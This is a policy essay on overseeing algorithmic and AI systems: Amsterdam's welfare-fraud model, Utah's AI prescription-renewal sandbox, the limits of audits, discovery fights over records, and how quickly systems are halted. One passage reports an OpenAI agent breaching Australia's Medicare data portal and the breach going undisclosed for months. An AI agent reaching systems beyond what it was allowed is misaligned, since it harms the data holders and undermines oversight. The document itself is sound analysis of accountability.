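The first bias tests went badly. The figures below come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| First version of the model | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants it flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of all applicants it flagged wrongly | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants who did not need investigating | 33.3% | 39.6% |
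| Share of applicants not needing investigation whom it flagged | 43.9% | 25.9% |

By the second measure, the model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. By the third, it was worse for Dutch applicants, because a larger share of the Dutch applicants it flagged did not need investigating. If two groups really differ in how often their applications contain errors, an imperfect model generally cannot treat them equally on all these measures.

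The city chose to equalise the second measure in order to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This choice is reasonable, but it is a moral one, and someone who has been through a needless investigation can judge it at least as well as a statistician, provided somebody explains the options.

By the city's chosen measure, the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with non-Western nationalities as those with Western ones. Caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals. To correct the model, the team changed its training to give less weight to past cases in which non-Western applicants had made errors and more weight to those in which they had not. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished, but a gap between parents and other applicants grew.

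The city then ran a live pilot in 2023 with nearly 1,600 applications, and bias returned in the other direction. The model was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It sent more people for investigation, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

The city's own account, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favorable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. These questions are hard to settle because, according to Lighthouse, the pilot fully replaced the caseworkers' screening with the model, so the city could no longer compare the two.

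In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The city council agreed the following April. It had learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

The Participation Council's warning about discrimination proved better founded than the three approvals. But Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check. A panel that rejected every fraud algorithm would have been right about this one too, so a single case is weak evidence of good judgement. Stopping also had a drawback, because the city went back to caseworkers whose bias its own tests had revealed.

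The council did influence the model's variables, but an official with the power to stop the pilot did so only 20 months after the council asked, shortly before the city discontinued the council in 2024. The city now says citizen participation played "a crucial role" in developing the algorithm, which overstates the influence of the people it consulted, since they told it to stop. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed by the city in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still lists more equal treatment among its advantages.

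### When a majority approves

Most voters in Amsterdam will never apply for welfare, and most in Oakland have no reason to fear deportation, so a citywide vote can approve a system whose burdens fall on a few people. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which people on benefits rejected the use of AI in welfare decisions, and offering a right to appeal barely changed their minds. People who were not on benefits overestimated claimants' willingness to accept it. Elected councils acting in good faith may also misjudge what the people affected would accept.

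A veto would protect the affected group from the majority, but it would also make existing arrangements harder to change. In Amsterdam, a veto in 2022 would have spared applicants the pilot but left the caseworkers' bias in place. A power to delay seems a better compromise. For example, a panel could force a second vote after six months and require the council to answer the panel's objections in writing before then.

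The affected group also needs evidence of what the system does to it. Oakland's annual reports must cover the race of the people subject to each technology, unless the commission decides that collecting this would be too burdensome or intrusive. If the figures show that one group bears most of the burden, its members can use them as evidence in court, where protection under discrimination law does not depend on how many votes the group has.

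Without such protection, a minority may have to wait until other people feel threatened too. In San Diego, immigrant-rights groups had long campaigned against the cameras, but they secured a majority large enough to override the mayor only after the police had used the plate readers on one of their own officers.

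## The case for supervised trials before permanent rules

Supporters of regulatory sandboxes want a public office to suspend particular rules for a single company, so that it can gather evidence before anyone writes permanent rules. Before voting on plate readers, Oakland's council could look at how other cities had used them. In 2025 nobody had a similar record for software that renews prescriptions without a doctor, because no American state had allowed it. Utah used its sandbox to let an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions.

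### The cost of waiting

Patients who cannot get a renewal run out of their medicine, so banning a system that works also does harm. According to the survey figures Doctronic relies on, new patients wait about 26 days for a doctor's appointment in major American cities, and more than 45 in some markets (Medical Economics, 2026).

Matt Pavelle, who co-founded Doctronic, says that failure to take medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, he attributes about 30 per cent of the problem to friction in getting a prescription. On those figures, friction would account for about 37,500 deaths a year nationally and roughly 375 in Utah, which has about 1 per cent of the population. Pavelle has a product to sell, and his definition of friction includes patients being unable to afford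 their drugs, which software will not fix. But if easier renewals prevented even one in twenty of those deaths, a year's delay would mean about 19 more deaths in Utah.

Supporters also argue that existing rules were a poor fit from the start. Only licensed people may prescribe, so software that prescribes breaks the rule however well it performs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy argues in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that a rule can block a useful product for reasons unrelated to the harm legislators wanted to prevent. Legislators who rewrote the rule today would have to guess how the software behaves with real patients, which they could learn from a trial.

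Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, co-wrote the *JAMA* article *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* He and his co-authors argue that AI already rivals or beats doctors at five tasks: getting relevant information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic disease. They also expect AI alone to overtake doctors who use AI because, they argue, human corrections tend to make the results worse where AI consistently beats humans.

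If they are right, having a doctor review every renewal will eventually harm patients. But their claim is about where medicine is heading, and it is not evidence that any particular product has reached that point. A trial to test the claim would have to track patient outcomes, because a trial that measured only agreement with doctors would count a better system as wrong whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

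### What Utah agreed to

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can waive a rule only if the agency that enforces it also signs. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. Despite the word "Draft" in the title, all three parties signed the agreement on 23 and 24 October 2025, and it ran for 12 months. The programme went live in December 2025, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, though people often date the agreement to January 2026 because the state announced it then.

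The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed prescriber has already ordered the drug. It may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. The drugs it may renew, about 190 in all, include antidepressants, birth control, blood thinners and spironolactone, the heart drug that put the fictional clinic's patient in hospital.

A patient first proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine. The system checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database, then asks her about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It sends the renewal to her pharmacy if her answers fit the clinical guidelines, and otherwise passes the case to one of Doctronic's doctors. She can ask for a doctor at any point, and a pharmacist who has doubts can refer the renewal to a doctor.

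Much therefore depends on what the patient knows. The invented patient ticked "no changes" because nobody had told her about her potassium, and she might well have given Doctronic the same answer. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considers this weakness and examines whether the pilot should require access to the health record at a patient's usual clinic. The office's later slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI* (State of Utah), list better health-record requirements among the changes to the pilot.

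In return for these limits, the licensing division promised not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against the renewals. It also promised not to discipline a Doctronic doctor who relies on the AI, has no contact with the patient and is only named as the prescriber. The office tells patients in its FAQ that a licensed doctor's name is on every renewal and that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians are "untouched". That is hard to reconcile with the signed agreement, in which the division agreed not to discipline the named doctor for that role. Patients kept their right to sue.

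Doctors' review of the system's work was to shrink in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The agreement requires doctors to review all cases in phase two, and Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the phase the same way. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10 per cent of cases in that phase, but that figure fits phase three.

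The office has since changed when phase two can begin. Each group of drugs must now reach 250 filled prescriptions, and the office must approve the move. This is an improvement because, under the original rule, 250 patients spread across 190 drugs could have meant one or two for each drug, and Doctronic could have started sending out unreviewed prescriptions for blood thinners after handling mostly allergy pills.

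Every month, Doctronic must report how many renewals its system approved and refused, how often doctors agreed, and what patients complained about, along with a random sample of cases with the names removed. It must also tell the office about any harm to a patient it learns of, and submit a final report within 30 days of the trial's end. The agreement lists what the company must measure but sets no numerical targets for the system.

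Either side can end the agreement at any time and for any reason. Doctronic would then lose its protection, and further renewals by the AI would again count as unlicensed practice. A regulator usually has to find a defect or a breach before ordering a recall, but Doctronic has accepted in advance that the state needs no grounds. However, an office can make such an agreement only with a company that needs a rule waived.

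### The first five months

The state published early results in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare both report them. Neither gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The right-hand column below assumes 250 cases, the original size of phase one, only to give a sense of scale.

| Result | Reported share | If there were 250 cases |
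|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of all cases | 180 |
| First doctor agreed | 91% of those | 164 |
| First or second doctor agreed | 97% of those | 175 |
| AI passed the case to a doctor | 28% of all cases | 70 |
| Doctor thought this was right | 69% of those | 48 |
| Doctor thought this was overcautious | 31% of those | 22 |

The doctors who did the reviewing worked with Doctronic, which had an obvious interest in the result. The state has started an independent review.

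The first doctor did not accept 9 per cent of the recommendations, wanting more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor reviewed these cases and usually thought the AI had gathered enough, which raised agreement to 97 per cent. This procedure could only increase agreement, because second doctors did not review the renewals that the first doctor approved, some of which they might have rejected.

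A more basic problem is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected, so they could all miss a dangerous test result that the patient did not know about.

The state's AI office accepted the unnecessary referrals, calling overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That might well help patients, but the five-month figures would then describe a version no longer in use.

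### What an absence of serious events can establish

About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Statisticians use the rule of three to judge how reassuring such a record is. If *n* cases pass without a serious event, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*.

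The rule follows from asking how bad the true rate could be before a clean record became a surprise. If each case has a probability *p* of a serious event, the chance of *n* cases in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which leaves *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

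| Cases with no serious event | 95% upper bound on the rate | Events per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A phase one with no incidents would still be compatible with serious harm to about one patient in 83. Software that seriously harmed one patient in 1,000 would cause no incidents in 250 cases 78 per cent of the time.

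Even these bounds are too optimistic for Utah. They assume that later patients resemble the early ones and that somebody notices every serious event, but a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell Doctronic. In phase one a doctor can also block a bad renewal before it does harm, so a clean record at that stage is better evidence about the AI and the doctor together than about the AI alone.

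A count of dangerous recommendations, whether or not a doctor stopped them, would be more useful. Doctronic has given the state similar data by rating the risk in cases where its system and the doctors disagreed. It rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate". By phase three, though, doctors would review at most a tenth of renewals, so they would have at least a 90% chance of missing any given dangerous one.

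The rule of three also cannot show whether the AI is more dangerous than ordinary care. Doctronic points out in its application that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, and nobody checks those renewals as closely as the pilot's. If ordinary renewals led to serious harm in 1 per cent of cases and the AI halved that rate, a trial would need about 4,700 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The agreement does not provide for a comparison group, and the office acknowledged at three months that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

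### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked for the pilot's immediate suspension, complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only once the system was live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave the example of a blood thinner, which can become dangerous if the patient has since developed a stomach ulcer (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

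The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the licensing division and the AI office replied that the pilot already met the standard of care because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. They said that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role was advisory. In a footnote, they suggested that the members had sidestepped the open-meetings law by writing a letter outside a public meeting. But they invited the board to look at the pilot's data and comment on future proposals.

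The state had a fair answer about the risk in April, but a weaker one about the board's main worry, the later phases in which the AI would act before any doctor looked. The state could also have avoided much of the quarrel by asking the medical board's members before the launch. That would have been natural, since Doctronic's application had promised to share its results with the board and presented the trial as a chance for the board to learn.

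Relations have improved since. Boyd, the AI office's director, told Fierce Healthcare that the office had set up a working group with the board. According to the office's FAQ, outside clinicians and the working group now comment on clinical proposals before approval, and applicants must revise their plans in response. The office has asked the board to help assess about 40 new proposals. The head of the licensing division still holds the veto, not the board.

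### Other critics and the state's replies

Eric Bressman, who co-wrote one of the proposals to license clinical AI, thinks Utah did things in the wrong order. In *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026), he objects to a pattern in which companies choose their own benchmarks, persuade a regulator to accept them, and "deploy first while promising to study performance later". The main study in Doctronic's application supports this criticism. The company's own team compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care consultations, and the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 per cent. The study tested the diagnosis of new illnesses, which is a different task from deciding whether a two-year-old prescription is still safe.

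The AI office replies that a company may propose benchmarks, but the office and the relevant regulator must approve them. Bressman's objection still has merit in Doctronic's case, because its agreement had no pass marks to approve. He also argues that the software is a medical device under Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance, which would put it under federal control. The office says its pilots leave the FDA's powers intact. That is true, but it does not settle whether Doctronic needs the FDA's permission.

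Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, is more sympathetic. She thinks the pilot deserves "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand", because it can be hard to see a doctor in rural areas. But in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello (2026) criticised the lack of any plan for independent evaluation and noted that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for errors. She also pointed out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for other checks, which is a useful effect that nobody wrote into the rule.

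The state acted on much of this. It started a third-party evaluation, had the terms changed to clarify liability, and now forbids companies in the sandbox from broadly disclaiming responsibility for medical harm. They must also carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or insure themselves. Patients can get only a limited number of renewals before they have to see a clinician, which preserves some of the check-ups. Mello is listed among the state's healthcare AI advisers.

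The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the medical board in June. It argued that agreement rates "do not, standing alone" establish that the tool is safe to use independently. It wanted evidence on whether the system misses important problems or serves some groups of patients worse, and urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent researchers had validated the system. The state's third-party evaluation might provide some of this evidence, but checking Doctronic's figures would not be enough, because the agreement rates could be accurate even if the tool were unsafe.

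These demands are reasonable, but the sandbox's supporters would point out that nobody can observe how the system performs without a doctor's prior approval until somebody lets it work that way. Utah's phase two is a sensible compromise, since a doctor reviews every case soon afterwards and can correct a mistake while the patient is still early in a 30- or 90-day supply. Some mistakes would do harm before that review, which is a reason to admit the riskiest drugs last. The state has already removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

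### From a trial to a rule

Seven months after the announcement, the pilot was still in phase one. The original permission was due to expire in late October 2026, and the office had said it would have to decide whether to continue the pilot. The office can grant up to two one-year extensions.

By then the sandbox had grown well beyond Doctronic. On 5 October the state approved Nolla Health's AI system to write first-time prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by two more companies, Legion and August AI, and reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, had signed on.

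The newer safeguards are tougher. Two independent doctors must approve each of Nolla's early prescriptions, and the system must agree with doctors at least 95 per cent of the time across hundreds of cases before they can switch to reviewing prescriptions after the fact. A serious injury must be reported to regulators within 24 hours, and doctors must then go back to reviewing every case in advance. The office has evidently learned how to write a better agreement, but it has learned much less about whether autonomous renewal is safe, and it moved on to diagnosis and new prescriptions before the first pilot's twelve months were up.

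The office reports to the legislature every November and can recommend changes to the law. Its slides for the medical board list several possible permanent systems, including licences for AI, supervision by a collaborating doctor and a framework modelled on clinical trials. The office is also supposed to foster innovation, so it has some reason to see its own experiments as successes. Its recommendations would be easier to trust if independent evaluators published their findings, including unfavourable ones.

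Other places may be less careful about the time limit. Texas, Arizona and Delaware have sandboxes too, and a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in 2025 would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal rules for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. After ten years, few clinics might still have the staff to take the work back, and a regulator that disliked the results would find it very hard to end the waiver.

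## Can outsiders find out what a system did?

Utah's AI office gets monthly figures from Doctronic because the company needed a rule waived. Most outside bodies have nothing comparable to offer in exchange for information, and a licensing board, court or residents' panel has to get it from the provider or deployer it is examining. In the best-documented disputes, outsiders obtained a lot of information, but only after years in court.

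### Learning that something happened

Outsiders can ask for the records of an incident only if they know it happened. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody told the government until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

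The portal's own access logs might have revealed an intrusion, but probably not that an AI agent was behind it or what task the agent was trying to complete. Data breach laws usually require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, but it cannot report one it has not noticed.

Outsiders also lose evidence when they have to wait. The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep logs for at least six months, so a three-month delay uses up half of that minimum, and many ordinary server logs last less than three months.

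### What an auditor can learn by querying a system

Outsiders can test some systems without seeing any records. With black-box access, an auditor sends inputs and studies the outputs, as any user could. These tests can prove that a system has faults, including some kinds of discrimination.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) describes the limits of auditing a system only by querying it. Good answers do not show how the system will handle inputs the auditor never tried. The auditor also cannot test the model separately from its filters, so a dangerous model behind a good filter looks safe until somebody removes the filter.

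The paper therefore argues that auditors should have access to the model's internals, which lets them search for failures more efficiently. It also argues for access to "outside-the-box" information, including the developer's documents, training data, internal test results and deployment details.

At the invented clinic, an auditor who typed high potassium results into the renewal software would have seen it refuse the prescription every time. Uploading a result as a scanned page would have exposed the fault in minutes, but only if the auditor had thought to try it. A list of the fields the software reads would have shown the auditor where the problem was.

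Querying is an even weaker way to investigate past behaviour. If the bank had corrected its document index before an auditor arrived, its agent, when queried, would have applied the new arrears policy and left Ms Novak's account alone. Access to the model's internals would not have helped much either, because they do not record which policy the agent retrieved on 9 March.

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define auditability as an AI system's capacity to be independently assessed against legal, ethical and technical standards. This depends on organisations keeping logs, documentation and traceable data, and a system can be auditable even if nobody can explain how the model reaches its answers.

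However, Verma and colleagues also report that AI developers, who often work on several projects at once, tend to see documentation as time-consuming and optional. Auditors with a right of access may therefore find that the documents they need were never written.

### Who decides what goes into the records

Organisations design most of their records for their own purposes. For *Accountability Capture* (2025), Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues surveyed 100 people who manage, build or use algorithmic systems. They recruited people with software experience in 21 countries through the online research panel Prolific. They asked what these people's organisations recorded, why, who decided this and what had changed as a result.

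Eighty-seven per cent of organisations kept records automatically. In 88 per cent of them, insiders, most often managers, helped decide what to record. More than half had sought outside guidance, but only 16 per cent of respondents said outsiders were mainly responsible for the decision.

| Why the organisation kept records | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| To monitor or improve the system's performance | 74% |
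| To check that it worked correctly, or find faults | 65% |
| To verify appropriate use | 51% |
| To monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| To comply with laws and regulations | 31% |

A log meant for improving performance may record every crash and response time but omit who gave the system permission to act. Few of the respondents' organisations had faced a serious test of their records, since only 11 per cent reported an outside query or challenge about them.

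The paper's title refers to how organisations rearrange their work so they can record it, and how staff then adapt to the recording. For example, employers who log badge swipes to check office attendance have found workers swiping in and going home. Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours, so it also had to start recording when people left.

Of the 58 respondents who said record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 thought the change was for the better, and some said colleagues had become more careful. But 23 of the 100 respondents said employees had resisted record-keeping or tried to evade it. One described colleagues "performing mass changes to information so that it fits their KPI requirements" (their performance targets) and reversing the changes after the audit.

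A hash-chained log that recorded every edit would expose this trick, but a copy of the database taken on the day of the audit would not. An investigator should therefore ask for the history of changes and give as little warning as possible.

The survey is small, and most respondents had no more than five years' experience, so some may not have known who set the rules. They were also describing other people's evasion. The figure of 23 per cent is therefore only a rough estimate, but the authors had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problem, since two of them, Cobbe and Singh, had helped to develop reviewability, which depends on good records.

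### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records that it would not volunteer. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that his insurer, UnitedHealthcare, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for almost a year of care until he died. His estate and another family sued in November 2023.

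They claim that the insurer let predictions from a tool called nH Predict override doctors' judgments. The tool compares a patient with about six million others in a database and predicts how many days of care the patient should need. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

The complaint says that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed against these denials, and that they won about 90 per cent of their appeals. The tool's error rate is probably lower than the 90 per cent people often quote, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

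The judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract, because the insurer's documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases. The court refused, and Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins later ruled on what the company had to produce. The table summarises her order of 9 March 2026 in *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota).

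| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Documents on its design, goals, approval and use, and its developers' names | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Oversight | The internal AI Review Board's documents on the tool, and its members' names | |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of those who recommend care after a hospital stay | The same records for other employees |
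| Investigations | Documents on government inquiries into AI in these claims | Internal inquiries into other algorithms |
| Money | Savings the company expected on these claims from buying the tool's maker, naviHealth | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |

This is a sensible limit for a contract claim. The case depends on who made the decisions, and rules on staff discipline may reveal more about that than source code would. But without the data, the families cannot properly check whether the predictions were accurate, or whether they were less accurate for some groups of patients, and a regulator would want to know both. What outsiders learn from a lawsuit depends on which claims survive.

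It is also slow. UnitedHealth had until 30 March to comply but got an extension to 29 April because it had tens of thousands of documents to produce, as Hilton reported in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29*. Elkins's *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026) then moved some deadlines to 6 and 20 May.

The two sides were still arguing in August. According to the families' lawyers in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the companies would not respond to a further request for documents until the families accepted a late addition to the defence. Under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the case should be ready for trial in December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's injury.

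Journalists were much faster, but they relied on a leak, which outsiders cannot count on. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported, citing internal documents, that naviHealth aimed to keep patients' stays within 1 per cent of the length its algorithm predicted. Potter adds that staff who missed the target risked discipline.

### ChatGPT logs and the privacy of users

In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, much of the evidence consists of private conversations between ChatGPT and people who are not involved in the case. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023, and other news publishers followed. The publishers want to establish, among other things, how often ChatGPT has reproduced their articles.

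The newspaper had already queried ChatGPT, and its complaint included long passages of its journalism that the system had produced. OpenAI replied that this had taken tens of thousands of attempts and prompts that no normal user would write. The queries showed that ChatGPT could reproduce the newspaper's work at length, but only the logs could show what it had produced for ordinary users.

OpenAI was deleting some of those logs, often because users had asked it to. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, declined to make the company keep everything, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By 13 May OpenAI had not said whether it would do so. Wang (2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*) therefore ordered it to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy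 law might require it.

A judge has good reason to act quickly when evidence is disappearing, but the order overrode the wishes of a huge number of people, few of whom had a chance to object. OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended in September 2025, after the parties reached an agreement, but the company had to retain what it had already saved.

The next dispute concerned a sample of 20 million chats that OpenAI had retained. The company offered to search the sample for conversations involving the publishers' work and hand over only those. On 7 November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. Her reasons were that OpenAI had spent months removing identifying details and that a court order already restricted the use of the material. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, as reported in ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs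 in copyright litigation*.

Removing names does not always make a chat anonymous, because someone who describes a rare illness and a dispute with an employer may still be recognisable. OpenAI's own proposal would have exposed fewer chats, but the publishers would have had to trust their opponent's search. A neutral expert could have searched the sample in a secure facility and released only the matches and some statistics. That would have protected users better, but the two sides would first have had to agree on what counted as a match.

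OpenAI's expert found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction in the sample of 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI says the publishers' experts found similarly tiny rates.

That is 1.2 instances per million conversations, so an auditor who held 10,000 ordinary conversations with ChatGPT would have had only about a 1 per cent chance of seeing one. But OpenAI has kept many billions of conversations, and 10 billion would contain about 12,000 instances at that rate.

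The true rate might be higher, because the sample contained only chats that OpenAI had retained, and people who used ChatGPT to get round a newspaper's paywall may have been more likely to delete theirs. OpenAI had also introduced a filter to stop its models from repeating protected text, so testing the current ChatGPT could not replace logs from before the filter. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million of those logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

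The publishers still do not believe they have all the relevant information. In July they asked the court to penalise OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). A lawyer for the Daily News said the company had spent two years misrepresenting how well it could search its training data and logs. In early November the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on whether they could win part of the case without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

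Unlike Ms Novak, these plaintiffs can afford experts and years of hearings.

### When courts presume that the computer works

Outsiders are far worse off if a court assumes the system was right. The British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its branches in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them.

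Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could rely on its records. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended abolishing the rule, partly because it thought most computer errors were either obvious or caused by what people had typed in. Parliament abolished it, and courts then presumed that a computer was working unless somebody produced evidence that it was not.

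Subpostmasters could see that their accounts were wrong, but Fujitsu, which kept a log of known errors, held the evidence of why. Before her trial in 2010, Seema Misra's lawyers asked for information about Horizon's faults but did not get enough to prove one. She went to prison while pregnant. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, along with 38 others, after finding that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or disclose what it knew.

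By suing together, 555 subpostmasters obtained Fujitsu's error records, which the Post Office had resisted producing. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Post Office had settled a few days earlier for £57.75 million, of which about £46 million went on legal and funding costs.

A 2024 Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions but left the presumption in place. Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming it. One difficulty is that a strict rule for all digital evidence could make prosecutors prove the reliability of every phone that had stored a text message. The ministry suggested concentrating on evidence that software generates and leaving out material that a device merely records.

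Paul Marshall and colleagues proposed a workable compromise in *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2021). A party relying on a computer system would first disclose its known errors, the changes made to it and any audits, so a defendant would no longer have to identify a fault before seeing the known errors. If the disclosure raised doubts about the system, the party relying on it would have to prove that it was reliable.

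The presumption fits AI particularly badly. A language model can run exactly as its developer intended and still state something false, so proof that the computer was working is weak evidence that its output was right. In civil claims over injuries, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive does nearly the opposite of the English rule and presumes a defect when a provider fails to disclose evidence as ordered.

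### Testing whether investigators can succeed

The UnitedHealth, OpenAI and Post Office cases are weak evidence of how often outsiders find out what happened, because most people who suspect a system never get to court. To test this properly, organisers would give independent investigators real logs from incidents whose causes the organisers already knew, and check whether the investigators could work out those causes.

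The organisers might choose 60 incidents from hospitals, banks and welfare offices. They would include some where the software worked properly and a person made the mistake, so that teams could not score well by always blaming the software. One set of teams could only query the current system, a second would also get the logs, and a third would get the logs, the design documents and interviews with staff.

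Each team would have to name the system version, the input and the people who contributed to the outcome. The organisers would record how long this took and how often a team blamed the wrong person. If teams with logs solved 45 of the 60 cases, their true success rate would probably lie between 63 and 84 per cent. That would be precise enough to show that logs have a clear advantage over querying if the teams that queried the system solved only 20.

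Organisations that volunteered for such a trial would probably keep better records than most, so a regulator with inspection powers should pick the sites at random and collect the logs without notice. The investigators could work in a secure room, since the logs would contain patients' and customers' data.

Finding incidents that companies never disclose would require a separate check. Regulators could compare a provider's reports with incidents that its customers recorded independently. If hospitals logged 50 failures of a system and the provider reported 30 of them, investigators relying on the provider would miss the other 20.

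## Can a system be stopped in time, and at what cost?

Once an authority decides to halt an AI system, it can often do so within hours. In the five cases below, the order came between one day and almost two years after a clear warning.

| System | Warning | Order | Days to order | Legal power | What stopped, and for whom | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise driverless cars | Collision, 2 October 2023 | 24 October 2023 | 22 | Suspension of state permits | Driverless cars in California; their passengers | Never, without a human driver |
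| ChatGPT | Data leak, 20 March 2023 | 30 March 2023 | 10 | GDPR limit on data processing | The service in Italy; all users there | 28 April 2023, after 29 days |
| DeepSeek | Regulator's questions, 28 January 2025 | 30 January 2025 | 2 | GDPR limit on data processing | App downloads in Italy; new users there | No agreed return |
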